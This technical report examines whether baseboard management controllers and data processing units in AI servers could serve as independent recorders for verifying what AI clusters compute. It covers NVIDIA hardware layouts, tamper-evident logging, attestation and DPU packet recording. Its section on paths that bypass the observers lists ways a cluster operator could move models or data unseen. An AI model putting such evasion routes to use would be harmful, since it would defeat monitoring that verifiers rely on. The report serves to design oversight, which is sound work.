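# Data processing units and baseboard management controllers as independent observation points in AI clusters

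## The separate computers inside an AI server

An AI server contains several computers. The main processors, together with the operating system that runs the AI work on them, form the host. The server also contains smaller computers with their own processors, memory and software. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), an always-powered computer on the motherboard that monitors and controls the server from outside the host. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own operating system. Data centers install BMCs so that staff can manage machines remotely, and DPUs so that the host does less of the work of moving data. Because neither runs on the host, each could also keep a record of the server's activity that does not come from the host's software. Such a record might help an outsider check what a cluster of AI servers is doing.

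*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the prover as an entity, such as a company or government, that makes a claim and aims to convince a verifier of it. The verifier is the party that checks the claim. In an AI cluster, which is an interconnected set of AI servers and their support equipment, the prover runs the machines and declares what they do. For example, it may declare that they only answer customers' questions, or that no training run has exceeded an agreed number of operations.

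The verifier can be a cloud provider, an assessor, a regulator or a rival state. A cloud provider may want to know what a customer does with rented servers, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names cloud providers as trusted intermediaries that could check usage under domestic regulation. An assessor may work inside an AI company by agreement with it. A regulator may have legal powers but few staff on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) frames its survey around how the United States and China, as rival states, could each check that the other keeps a bilateral agreement. Provers also differ widely in their access to the hardware. A cloud customer usually reaches the host only through a network connection, while a state can open the case and perhaps pressure the company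 that made the chips.

### Why the host's own logs are not enough

The easiest evidence to collect would be the logs the host already keeps. Linux, for example, has a built-in audit tool that records the requests programs make to the operating system. But these logs are vulnerable to anyone with root access, meaning full administrative rights over the machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who gains root and can then modify the logs in both memory and storage.

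The Nitro logging system uses cryptography to reveal changes to old log entries. The logging software and an outside auditor start with a shared secret. For each entry, the software computes a short tag from the entry and the current key, combines it with a running tag for the whole log, and immediately overwrites the key with a new one. An intruder who breaks in later finds only later keys and cannot produce valid tags for altered old entries, so the auditor's recomputed tag will not match. Nitro lost almost no entries under loads at which other loggers dropped 31 to 98 percent of theirs.

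That protects only the entries written before the attacker took control. This is valuable against an ordinary break-in, because the log preserves a record of the break-in. But a prover that runs the cluster has had root since installation, so no entries predate its control. It can copy the starting secret and compute valid tags for any history it chooses.

Moving the log elsewhere offers limited protection. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, a 2023 paper on monitoring software as it runs, says that sending logs to a remote system may reduce the risk of forgery but can amount to moving the problem to another place on the network. Some research systems send every event to an external device with unalterable storage and make the host wait until the device has stored it. Zhao and colleagues credit these systems with strong integrity but criticize them for being slow and requiring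 special hardware. Even in these systems, the host writes the entries and can therefore record false ones. A verifier therefore wants data that another device has collected, on the network link or the circuit board. Engineers call this arrangement out-of-band, meaning that it works through hardware and links that the host does not run.

### The parts of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a convenient example because the company publishes its parts list. The server weighs 142 kilograms, takes up ten units of a standard rack and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts.

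| Part | In the DGX B200 | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors | 2 Intel Xeon 8570, 56 cores each, with 2 TB of memory | Run Ubuntu Linux and feed work to the GPUs |
| GPUs | 8 B200, with 1,440 GB of memory in total | Do the arithmetic of training and running AI models |
| GPU switches | 2 NVSwitch chips | Carry data among the eight GPUs in the case |
| Cluster network cards | 8 ConnectX-7, up to 400 gigabits per second each | Link the GPUs to GPUs in other servers |
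| DPUs | 2 BlueField-3, two ports each | Connect the host to storage and management networks |
| BMC | 1, with a 1-gigabit port | Monitors the hardware and lets staff control it remotely |

Each ConnectX-7 card serves one GPU. NVIDIA calls network cards specialized for this GPU-to-GPU role SuperNICs. The name can be confusing because some SuperNICs use the same BlueField-3 chip as NVIDIA's DPUs. The newer NVIDIA DGX B300 keeps the layout, with eight ConnectX-8 cards at up to 800 gigabits per second and two BlueField-3 DPUs.

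The cards are divided according to the traffic they carry. North-south traffic passes between the cluster and the outside world, such as a customer's question and the model's answer. East-west traffic passes between machines inside the cluster, and during training it is largely arrays of numbers that GPUs exchange as they work on the same model. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) concentrate on north-south traffic because the results of any undeclared work must leave the cluster that way to be useful elsewhere. They regard east-west monitoring as an added layer that would capture the computation's data directly.

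In the DGX B200, the ConnectX-7 cards carry the GPUs' east-west traffic. The DPUs carry the host's north-south traffic, along with storage traffic that may never leave the building. The DPUs may not be the host's only route out, because the server also has an on-board 10-gigabit port and an optional two-port card in a third slot.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes four networks for B300-generation clusters: one for computation among GPUs, one for storage, an in-band network for managing servers through their operating systems, and an out-of-band network for managing them independently of those systems. The out-of-band network includes the server's own BMC and two more, one on each BlueField card.

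### What a BMC does

BMCs exist because administrators cannot practically attach a keyboard and screen to each of thousands of servers. *Advancing server manageability on Arm Neoverse Compute Subsystem (CSS) with OpenBMC* (El-Haj-Mahmoud and Walter, 2025) lists their duties as remote monitoring and control, deployment, maintenance of the hardware over its life, and troubleshooting. According to the server maker Supermicro's feature list, its BMCs read temperatures, fan speeds and power draw, keep an inventory of components and a log of hardware events, and can capture the screen when the host crashes. They also let an administrator switch the server on and off, use its console remotely, attach a virtual disk and replace firmware.

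The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that both measures the server and controls it. The US signals-intelligence agency NSA (2023), in a joint warning with the cybersecurity agency CISA, described BMC firmware as "highly privileged" and therefore open to abuse.

Baseboard management controllers have modest hardware. Supermicro's current boards use the ASPEED AST2600, a chip with two Arm Cortex-A7 cores and, on the newest boards, 4 GB of memory. Manufacturers supply their own management software for such chips. OpenBMC, a Linux distribution for management controllers in servers and network switches, is an open-source alternative.

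A BMC runs whenever the server has mains power. IBM's *IPMI Overview* describes a small processor that keeps running even when the main system is off. On the DGX B200, the front power light blinks slowly when the BMC has started but the host has not. The server needs at least three of its six power supplies to boot, and with fewer, only the BMC is available. The BMC is therefore the natural place to record when a server was on, though anyone who can unplug the server can still leave a gap in the record.

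The BMC's network connection is usually a separate 1-gigabit socket. Supermicro also offers a shared arrangement in which the BMC uses one of the server's ordinary network ports. The dedicated socket suits a verifier better because the BMC's reports travel over their own cable. Even with a dedicated socket, the BMC is still connected to the host. El-Haj-Mahmoud and Walter describe a channel inside the server through which the host queries the BMC and sends it information such as how far start-up has progressed. Some of what a BMC logs may therefore come from the host, so a verifier would have to know which entries come from sensors.

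In some newer designs the BMC sits on a plug-in module, so an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne count this module and the network card among the parts that a verification scheme could repurpose. Because the module is removable, a prover could also take out one that a verifier had installed.

### What a DPU does

DPUs came out of cloud computing. According to *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025), large cloud companies such as Amazon found that about 30 percent of their processor cores were busy with networking, storage and security infrastructure, which meant they needed nearly half again as many servers to do the same amount of customers' work. Amazon designed its own cards, called Nitro, to take the infrastructure work off the host, and other companies developed similar cards for general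 sale.

The cards also had a security purpose. A cloud provider rents hosts to strangers, so it prefers not to enforce its network rules with software on a machine the tenant controls. Putting those rules on a separate card keeps the provider's functions apart from the tenant's. This is the closest commercial equivalent to what a verifier wants, except that the machine's owner controls the card.

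An ordinary network card moves data and does a few fixed calculations on it. A SmartNIC is a programmable network card. A DPU also has general-purpose processors and a standalone Linux software stack, according to *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026). Vendors use different names, and Intel calls its version an infrastructure processing unit.

The BlueField-3 has 8 or 16 Arm A78 cores, and its DPU models have 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA's user guide lists a 128 GB solid-state drive for applications and logs, and separate flash memory for the operating system. *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering particle-physics data, used a BlueField-3 with Ubuntu and ran programs on it either directly or in containers. A logging program would be ordinary software on such a system. The card is more capable than the BMC, which has two small cores, but weak compared with the host.

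Unlike the server's BMC, the DPU card has no always-on power supply. It draws up to 66 watts through its slot and the rest through a cable from the server's power supplies, for a maximum of 150 watts. The card's own BMC becomes available only once the server powers the card. Whoever controls the server's power therefore decides when the DPU can record.

Besides its two fast ports, the card has a 1-gigabit out-of-band socket that lets an administrator manage it without going through the host. The card acts as a separate computer only in some configurations. NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes a B200 cluster design in which the BlueField-3 cards run in "NIC mode", which makes them serve as ordinary network cards. A cluster can therefore contain thousands of DPUs, none of them ready to observe anything. A verifier would first have to get the prover to change the setting.

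### Firmware, signatures and fingerprints

A record from a BMC or a DPU is only as reliable as the software that produced it. That software begins with firmware, which the US standards institute NIST describes as low-level control software stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change what the device measures and reports.

The usual protection is a digital signature. A signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. Changing even one character of the data makes the check fail. Device makers sign their firmware this way, and a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the maker's signature. Petrie and Aarne add rollback protection, which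 stops someone from reinstalling a genuine older version with known faults. They also caution that physical tampering during start-up can defeat the signature check on chips without suitable defenses.

Each piece of software can check the next before starting it. This chain of checks begins with the root of trust, a chip or fixed code. NIST's glossary describes roots of trust as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Every later check depends on the root of trust being correct, so none of them can reveal a fault in it.

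Attestation reports the result to a remote party. The device signs a statement of which firmware and settings it is running, and the recipient compares the statement with a list of acceptable values. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which describes the roles in this exchange but does not set a standard for it, calls whatever appraises the statement the "Verifier". A prover's own server could fill that role, whereas in this report the word means the party that distrusts the prover. An attestation identifies only software, and does not show whether the cables ran to the right place or whether traffic took another route.

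A hash commitment lets a verifier check whether data has changed since the prover committed to it. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The prover hands over the fingerprint at the start and keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the data, it can recompute the fingerprint to detect any change. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link for an observer, supply the traffic to be fingerprinted, and the verifier later challenges a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges hit at least one false record about 96 percent of the time, regardless of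 the total number of records.

Commitments suit provers with secrets to keep, because the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about data that is hard to guess, such as model weights. A commitment fixes the data only from the moment the prover hands over the fingerprint, so it doesn't protect against earlier falsification.

### Three meanings of independence

When engineers call a BMC or a DPU independent, they generally mean that it has its own processor and operating system. That alone does little to show that a verifier can rely on the device's evidence. The BlueField-3 in the SkimROOT work, for instance, accepted remote logins from the host it was attached to. For a verifier, "independent" can mean three different things.

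Independence can mean that software with full control of the host cannot change or delete entries on the BMC or DPU, or feed either device false ones. A cloud provider needs this property against a customer, since the provider owns the hardware and the customer controls only the host. It is the only one of the three properties that cloud companies had a commercial reason to pursue.

Independence can also mean that the cluster's owner cannot alter the record, which is much harder to achieve. An owner holds the administrator passwords, chooses the settings, installs updates, and can move a cable or swap a card. A regulator, or an assessor inside an AI company, needs protection against all of this because the owner is the prover, the party whose claims are being checked. BMCs and DPUs were designed for their owners to control, so a verifier has to add protection: keys the owner does not hold,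 seals, inspections, or a second source of data for comparison.

Independence can also mean that the maker cannot alter the record. A company that signs firmware can also sign a version that misreports, whether by choice or under orders from its government. The chip itself could also be compromised. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique for verifying chips during design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The dangers include malicious circuit designs bought from third parties and substituted chips inside a package, and no software update can repair them once the hardware is in use. Both sides of an agreement between rival states are at risk, because a doctored device might hide the prover's activity from the verifier or leak the prover's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor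 that both sides must trust by using passive optical splitters, which let the prover and the verifier each watch the links that matter to them.

Improving one of these properties can weaken another. For example, if an owner replaces the maker's BMC software with a version of OpenBMC that the owner has compiled and signed, the ability to introduce false readings through an update passes from the maker to the owner.

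## Which traffic and activity each component can reach

A BMC or DPU can record only what reaches it, so a verifier needs the cluster's wiring plan early on. NVIDIA publishes recommended layouts, called reference architectures, which cluster builders follow more or less closely. The number and speed of the cards vary between these layouts, but the same kinds of link recur.

| Link | What travels on it | Component on the path |
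|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Data between GPUs in the same server or rack | NVSwitch chips |
| Compute network | Data between GPUs in different servers or racks | ConnectX cards |
| Storage network | Training data, model files, checkpoints | DPU, if the design has one |
| In-band network | Customers' requests, job scheduling, software downloads | DPU, if the design has one |
| Out-of-band network | Hardware monitoring and remote control | The server's BMC and the DPU card's own BMC |

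NVLink is NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs and is much faster than ordinary networking. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training so that the run can resume after a failure.

The BMC is not on any of the links that carry the AI workload's data, so it provides only indirect evidence about the workload. GPUs exchange data with one another without sending it through the DPU.

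### The eight-GPU server

The DGX H100 and H200, which preceded the B200, contain no DPU. According to NVIDIA, they reach the storage and management networks through two more ConnectX-7 cards, the same type that serves the GPUs. A verifier who wanted DPU records from an H100 cluster of this design would first have to get the prover to install DPUs.

By default, one port on each of the DGX B200's BlueField-3 cards uses Ethernet and the other uses InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers. In NVIDIA's (2025) reference architecture for B200 clusters, these cards connect to both the storage network and the in-band network, which links the server to the job scheduler and to code repositories and data sources outside the cluster. If the prover switched the cards out of NIC mode, a program on them could therefore reach incoming datasets, outgoing checkpoints, and a deployed model's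 requests and answers.

Supermicro sells eight-GPU servers in which all eight GPU network cards are BlueField-3 SuperNICs and a separate BlueField-3 DPU handles storage and in-band management. According to NVIDIA, the single-port 400-gigabit versions of these SuperNICs have eight Arm cores and 16 GB of memory, half as much of each as the dual-port DPU. Every GPU's link to other servers therefore has a general-purpose processor beside it, unlike in a DGX. With so few cores for such a fast link, that processor is probably better suited to counting and sampling traffic than to copying all of it.

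### The 72-GPU rack

NVIDIA's NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays. Each compute tray has four GPUs and runs its own operating system, so it counts as a host. A copper backplane connects all 72 GPUs over NVLink, so they can work like one very large GPU.

A GB200 tray contains four ConnectX-7 cards and two BlueField-3 cards. NVIDIA's *Networking* maps each port to a network. The ConnectX-7 ports join the compute network between racks. On each BlueField-3, one fast port joins the storage network and the other joins the network that administrators use to set up and manage the trays. The card's 1-gigabit socket and the tray's BMC both join the out-of-band network. The cluster's external link ends at a head node, a server that manages the others. When a customer outside the cluster exchanges data with a tray, the tray's DPU may therefore receive only the traffic sent inside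 the cluster, without the customer's own network address.

The GB300 tray has four ConnectX-8 cards and one BlueField-3. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a design in which the BlueField-3 runs in DPU mode. In this mode, the card's Arm processors control its network functions and the virtual switch that carries the card's host traffic. The DPU is therefore already where a verifier would want it for observing that traffic.

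In March 2026 NVIDIA said the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, was in full production and due to ship in the second half of the year. Each tray has four GPUs, eight ConnectX-9 cards and one BlueField-4. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the BlueField-4 as a Grace server processor and a ConnectX-9 in one package. It has 128 GB of memory, a 512 GB drive and its own AST2600 management controller. That makes it a far more capable recorder than the BlueField-3, though it still serves the storage and in-band networks.

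A rack contains many management controllers. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes one in each NVLink switch tray and a BMC port on each power shelf, in addition to those in the compute trays. The eight power shelves hold the power supplies that an eight-GPU server would keep in its own case, so a verifier would need readings from the shelves as well as the trays to measure the rack's total power.

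### How much data passes the DPU

The DGX B200 is a useful example, as long as every bandwidth figure counts data in one direction. NVIDIA quotes the speed of network ports in each direction but quotes NVLink bandwidth as the total of both directions. The 14.4 terabytes per second it quotes for the server's NVLink is therefore 7.2 terabytes per second in each direction.

The eight GPU network cards run at 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 3,200 gigabits, or 0.4 terabytes, per second. The two DPUs have four ports between them, also at up to 400 gigabits, for a total of 1,600 gigabits, or 0.2 terabytes, per second. The DPUs' share of the capacity is then:

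0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4 + 7.2) = 2.6 percent

Excluding NVLink, the DPUs account for a third of the server's network capacity. This share and the one that includes NVLink are both upper limits. According to NVIDIA, the dual-port BlueField-3 in the GB300 tray has a combined throughput of about 480 gigabits per second, well below the 800 gigabits of its two ports. If the same limit applies to the cards in the DGX B200, the DPUs' share including NVLink falls to 1.6 percent.

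The same calculation for one tray of each rack design gives similar results. The figures below are in gigabytes per second, in one direction.

| | DGX B200 server | GB200 tray | GB300 tray | Vera Rubin tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NVLink | 7,200 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| GPU network cards | 400 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| DPU ports | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DPU share | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

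The Vera Rubin column uses the speeds in WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reseller's copy of NVIDIA's text. For the GB300, the table assumes two 400-gigabit DPU ports. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud companies, sets them to 200 gigabits each, which halves the share. Between the GB300 and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the NVLink and GPU network speeds, while the DPU's ports stayed at 800 gigabits in total.

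These totals leave out the data that GPUs move to and from their own memory, which NVIDIA puts at up to 64 terabytes per second for the DGX B200. Counting it would reduce the DPUs' share to less than 0.3 percent.

The DPU's links often carry much less data than their capacity allows. NVIDIA's standard guideline for storage is 40 gigabytes per second of reads for a group of 32 B200 servers, or 1.25 per server. If the server's GPU links ran at only a tenth of their capacity, those reads would be about 0.16 percent of the data moving.

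Model calls take up even less bandwidth. nacicankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 32 servers with a total of 256 H100 GPUs might generate about 385,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. With formatting, each token takes about 250 bytes, so the answers amount to about 96 megabytes per second for the whole group. Each server's share is roughly 24 megabits per second, about as much as a high-quality video stream.

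Those few megabits contain the text of every answer, so the DPU is more useful than its small share of the data suggests. A DPU on this path could record what customers asked and what the model replied, although it could not check the arithmetic that produced the replies. It may also miss the connection between questions and replies. The estimate uses the arrangement of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which groups of four servers process prompts and groups of 18 generate answers. One server in such a group could receive the requests while the others exchange data only over the compute network. Little traffic at a server's DPU is therefore weak evidence that the server's GPUs are idle.

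### BlueField Astra

In January 2026 NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, which extends the DPU's control to the GPU network cards. In a Vera Rubin tray, each ConnectX-9 network card has a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4 DPU. In earlier designs, software on the host configured the GPU network cards. With Astra, the DPU configures them instead, and NVIDIA says it can "program, configure, and monitor" them without relying on the host's processors.

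NVIDIA also says that the DPU now "controls all network I/O" of the compute node, meaning everything that enters or leaves it by network. The rest of the description suggests that not all of this data passes through the DPU. Network engineers distinguish between the control plane, which sets the rules for traffic, and the data plane, which moves the traffic. Astra moves the control plane of the ConnectX-9 cards to the DPU. The cards enforce the rules in their own hardware, and tenants still use the cards directly to move AI data. NVIDIA does not describe any copy of that data going to the DPU.

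The eight ConnectX-9 cards in a tray can carry 6,400 gigabits per second in each direction, eight times the network speed of the BlueField-4, so the DPU could not forward a full copy of that traffic over its own ports.

Earlier BlueField cards worked in a similar way. NVIDIA's *vSwitch and Representors Model* explains that a virtual switch on the card's Arm cores can receive all the host's traffic. Alternatively, the cores can program forwarding rules into the card's hardware, so that most packets bypass them. Astra appears to put these two roles, setting the rules and forwarding the packets, on separate cards.

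According to the published description, Astra gives the DPU access to the settings of the GPU network cards and the rules they enforce. The DPU very likely also receives counters, such as bytes sent and errors on each port, because network cards routinely keep them and NVIDIA says the DPU monitors the cards, though it does not list the readings. There is no evidence that Astra gives the DPU the contents of GPU traffic. A future version could copy selected packets to the DPU for inspection, but a verifier who relies on this should ask for a demonstration.

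Settings and counters could still help check compliance with an agreement that limited how many GPUs could train one model together. A record of the settings could show which servers were able to exchange data over the compute network at a given time, and counters could show whether they did. Neither would cover NVLink, so the 72 GPUs inside a rack could work together without either showing it.

Under Astra, the cloud company still controls the DPU, so if the company is the prover, it can change both the rules and the software that reports them.

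### Clusters built without BlueField

Many Vera Rubin racks may lack the DPU that Astra needs. Chu and colleagues expect only a handful of customers to adopt the BlueField-4, namely CoreWeave and smaller cloud companies with less capacity to customize their hardware. They expect most hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to replace it with their own network module or a cheaper ConnectX-9. A plain ConnectX-9 would leave the verifier without a general-purpose computer on the north-south path. An in-house module might be as capable as a BlueField, but the verifier would need the hyperscaler's documentation and cooperation to use it.

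Amazon's Nitro cards, which do the job of a DPU in its own servers, are the clearest example of an in-house design. Chu and colleagues list Amazon's Trainium 3 chips among the competitors to NVIDIA's rack-scale systems. A Nitro card between a Trainium server and the rest of the network could record the traffic on that path, but data that chips exchange over direct links inside the rack would presumably bypass it, just as GPU traffic over NVLink bypasses a BlueField.

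Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, have a much larger internal network. A TPU pod can link more than 9,000 chips before any traffic has to go to another pod. An entire training run for a leading model could finish without using the links between pods, as nacicankaya points out. An observer outside the pod would have to rely on north-south and storage traffic, which would show what entered and left the pod but not what the chips sent each other.

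Huawei builds its AI clusters around its own Ascend chips, and a verifier can't infer their layouts from NVIDIA's. The verifier would have to begin with a wiring plan from the prover that lists the network card on every external link, along with each card's firmware and operating mode. Inspectors would then have to check the plan against the machines.

### Paths that bypass the observers

Data can bypass a DPU even when the DPU is present and running in the right mode. NVLink is the largest such path. A GB300 rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A prover could therefore run such a model entirely within one rack, and only its inputs and outputs would have to cross the DPU.

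The gap is likely to grow because NVIDIA plans a Vera Rubin Ultra system that joins 576 GPUs in eight racks by NVLink, and a later one with 1,152. The NVLink switches have their own operating system, and NVIDIA's management software collects readings from them. That could provide another source of counters, but the prover would control it as well. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing, its technology for protecting data in use, across the NVLink connections, so even an observer with access to those links might be unable to read what they carry.

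Data can bypass the DPU simply by leaving through another network card. On the DGX B200, it could use the on-board 10-gigabit port or the optional third card, which has two ports that run at 100 gigabits per second each. The GPU network cards can also use Ethernet. At full speed, a one-terabyte model would take 80 seconds to leave through a 100-gigabit port and about 13 minutes through the 10-gigabit port. NVIDIA's reference architectures leave some ports unconnected, but those ports remain in the machine.

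Re-cabling can turn a GPU network card into a route to the outside. In some designs, changing the switch settings could do the same. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a two-rack GB300 cluster in which the compute and north-south networks share switches to save money. VLANs, which are labels that tell switches which machines may exchange traffic, keep the networks apart, so someone who can change the switch settings could send outside traffic through a GPU card. NVIDIA's designs with four or more racks make this harder by putting the compute network on separate switches. Astra could also help, since the DPU would set the rules for the GPU cards, but only if the verifier could trust the DPU's own software.

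Storage inside the server creates another gap. The DGX B200 has eight 3.84-terabyte data drives, and a GB200 tray has four. NVIDIA recommends keeping a local copy of training data after the first read, because training goes over the same data many times. The DPU would then record one read of the dataset even if the run used it ten times. A prover could also write checkpoints only to the local drives, and the DPU would not record them. On some Supermicro servers, staff can remove drives while the machine is running, and a single 3.84-terabyte drive can hold the one-terabyte model in the example above.

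A verifier could reduce this gap by asking the prover to remove the local drives. BlueField's SNAP feature makes remote storage appear to the host as a local drive, so reads and writes would go through the DPU. That would probably slow some workloads, and the host would still keep recently used data in memory.

Data can also move more slowly between the host and the out-of-band management network through the BMC's virtual disk feature, which doesn't use the DPU's fast ports. At one gigabit per second, the one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours. NVIDIA's design for eight-GPU Rubin servers gives the out-of-band network separate uplinks so that administrators can still reach the cluster after a failure. An observer who watched only the main uplink would miss any data that left through the separate ones.

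Closing these paths requires physical checks. Inspectors could compare ports and cards with the wiring plan, block unused ports, and keep a record of every drive. The BMC's component inventory could help reveal an added card, although some of its entries may come from the host. Optical taps where fibers leave the building could catch external traffic that bypassed the DPUs, provided the site had no other connection to the outside.

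### Coverage by activity

The table assumes the DPU runs in DPU mode and nobody uses a bypass path. "Reaches" means the data arrives at the component, which may be unable to read it if the host has encrypted it. The Astra column lists only what Astra adds to an ordinary DPU.

| Activity | DPU | Added by Astra | BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Reaches requests and answers on its own ports | Nothing | Nothing |
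| Storage reads | Reaches reads from remote storage, but not from local drives or memory | Nothing | Nothing beyond an inventory of drives |
| Checkpoint writes | Reaches writes to remote storage, but not to local drives | Nothing | Nothing |
| Traffic between GPUs | Nothing | Rules and probably counters for the compute network; nothing for NVLink | Nothing |
| Computation inside a GPU | Nothing directly | Nothing | Indirect signs, such as heat and power draw |
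| Power | Nothing about the whole server | Nothing | The server's power draw; a rack's total requires the power shelves' readings |

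## Recording network traffic on a data processing unit

In DPU mode, every packet between the host and the DPU's ports passes through the card, but many may never reach a processor that could record them. Networks carry data in packets, typically of up to about 1,500 bytes each on Ethernet. Each packet has headers, which give addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds the content. What a DPU can record depends on how its network hardware and Arm cores divide the work of handling packets.

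### The path of a packet

When a packet arrives, the card's network hardware reads its headers and looks for a matching rule in a flow table stored in the hardware. A flow is a series of packets with the same source, destination and protocol, such as one customer's connection to a model. Each rule pairs a pattern with an action, such as dropping the packet or passing it to the Arm cores. Software on the DPU can write these rules through DOCA Flow, part of NVIDIA's toolkit for programming BlueField cards. According to NVIDIA, the rules can send incoming packets to the cores or straight to the host, and outgoing packets to the cores or straight to the external port.

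According to NVIDIA's *Virtual Switch on DPU*, the card's virtual switch can use either route. Virtual switches commonly combine the two by sending the first packet of a new flow to the cores, which write a rule that the hardware uses to forward the rest. A recording program on the cores might then receive only the first packet of a terabyte transfer, although the hardware can still count the others.

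An operator can also choose which flows to inspect. With Suricata, an open-source program that searches traffic for signs of attack, DOCA Flow can send some flows to the Arm cores and let others bypass them. Whoever writes the flow rules controls what a recorder receives, so a verifier would need a record of the rules as well as the traffic.

The hardware also has trouble with irregular traffic. *Using DPDK on embedded RISC-V cores of a NIC* (Kozlyuk, 2026) lists fragmented traffic, invalid packets and broken sessions among the limits of hardware rules, along with support for only some protocol fields. A cautious setup would send any packet that matches no rule to the Arm cores. Kozlyuk's talk covers an alternative on the BlueField-3, where small RISC-V processors handle packets while the Arm cores manage the rules. The card can place packets directly in these processors' cache, but the processors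 take longer to access the memory of the DPU or the host.

Recording traffic on the DPU requires the card to be in DPU mode. Haryachyy (2026), in *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs*, found that a mode change takes effect only after a complete power-off of the server. Restarting the host or resetting the card's firmware leaves the old mode in place. A prover who wanted to turn the DPU back into an ordinary network card would have to cut the server's power, which its BMC could log. The power cut can also destroy evidence, because files that the DPU wrote moments earlier may come back empty, so a recorder should promptly send its records elsewhere.

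### Levels of recording

Counters are the records that take the least processing, because the network hardware counts packets and bytes for each port or rule and the cores only read the totals. Counters could show that a server sent out a terabyte on a day when it was supposed to be answering short questions, but not what the data contained.

A flow record adds each connection's addresses, protocol, start and end times, and amount of data. DOCA Flow can track connections in hardware, and NVIDIA says that rules based on this tracking also work on encrypted traffic. Flow records could distinguish a server that answers thousands of customers from one that exchanges data with a single unexplained machine. They are less useful behind a head node or another intermediary that hides the customers' addresses.

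Sampling records a fraction of the packets in full. Sending a one-terabyte model takes about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so a sample of one packet in 1,000 would contain about 670,000 of them. The same sampling rate would miss every packet of a ten-packet message 99 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding large transfers than short instructions.

The DPU can hash all the content instead of storing it, because the prover keeps the data. The difficulty is choosing what to hash. nacicankaya points out that operators rarely keep packet headers for long, so nobody could later reproduce a hash of the raw packets. The DPU could hash only the payloads, but then the prover could hide information in the headers. Storing the headers as well would roughly triple the verifier's storage. The DPU would also have to reassemble payloads into complete messages, because packets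 can arrive twice or in the wrong order.

Full copies of network traffic let a verifier investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the traffic was recorded. They also take the most storage space and put customers' text, and possibly model weights, on another device.

The table below estimates the storage each level needs per day. The inference server sends 24 megabits per second, its share of the traffic in the previous section's model-serving example. The busy link carries 100 gigabits per second in one direction all day.

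| Level | Inference server | Busy link | Work for the Arm cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, 100 read every second | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB | Almost none |
| Flow records, 48 bytes each | 0.1 GB | 4 GB | Some for each connection |
| One packet in 1,000 | 0.3 GB | 1,080 GB | Some for each sampled packet |
| One 32-byte hash per megabyte | 0.01 GB | 35 GB | Reading every byte |
| Full copies | 260 GB | 1,080,000 GB | Reading and storing every byte |

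The flow-record row assumes 25 new connections per second for the inference server and 1,000 for the busy link. The BlueField-3's 128 GB drive could hold full copies of about half a day of the inference server's traffic, but only ten seconds of the busy link's.

Hashes need little storage but a lot of computation. The 16 Arm cores in Haryachyy's BlueField-3 run at 2.13 gigahertz, for a total of about 34 billion cycles per second. If hashing takes two cycles per byte, which is plausible for cores with built-in support for it, they could hash at most 17 gigabytes (136 gigabits) per second while doing nothing else. Dedicated hardware would be faster. According to nacicankaya's estimate, hashing and header-reading at 400 gigabits per second would take less than a quarter of a mid-range programmable chip costing about $4,000.

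### Speed tests on BlueField-3

Haryachyy's October 2026 tests measured the highest packet rate that the BlueField-3's Arm cores could sustain on one port while running VPP, an open-source packet-processing program. Haryachyy connected a second machine directly to the card's two 100-gigabit ports and flooded the card with packets. VPP compared each packet with a filter rule and dropped the matches.

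Small packets are the hardest case for filtering because the work depends mainly on the number of packets, and a 100-gigabit link carries far more 64-byte packets per second than 1,500-byte ones. Line rate is the most a link can carry at a given packet size.

Haryachyy's *Faster Packet Filtering on BlueField-3 Arm Cores with VPP's Native RDMA Driver* (2026) repeats the test with a different driver (the software that moves packets from the network hardware to VPP). For a fair comparison, Haryachyy also retested the old driver on the updated system. Each new result is the median of three 15-second trials, which agreed to within 1 percent.

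| Packet size | Original driver | Faster driver |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 59 million packets per second, 41% of line rate | 86 million, about 60% |
| 128 bytes | 52 million, 64% of line rate | Line rate |
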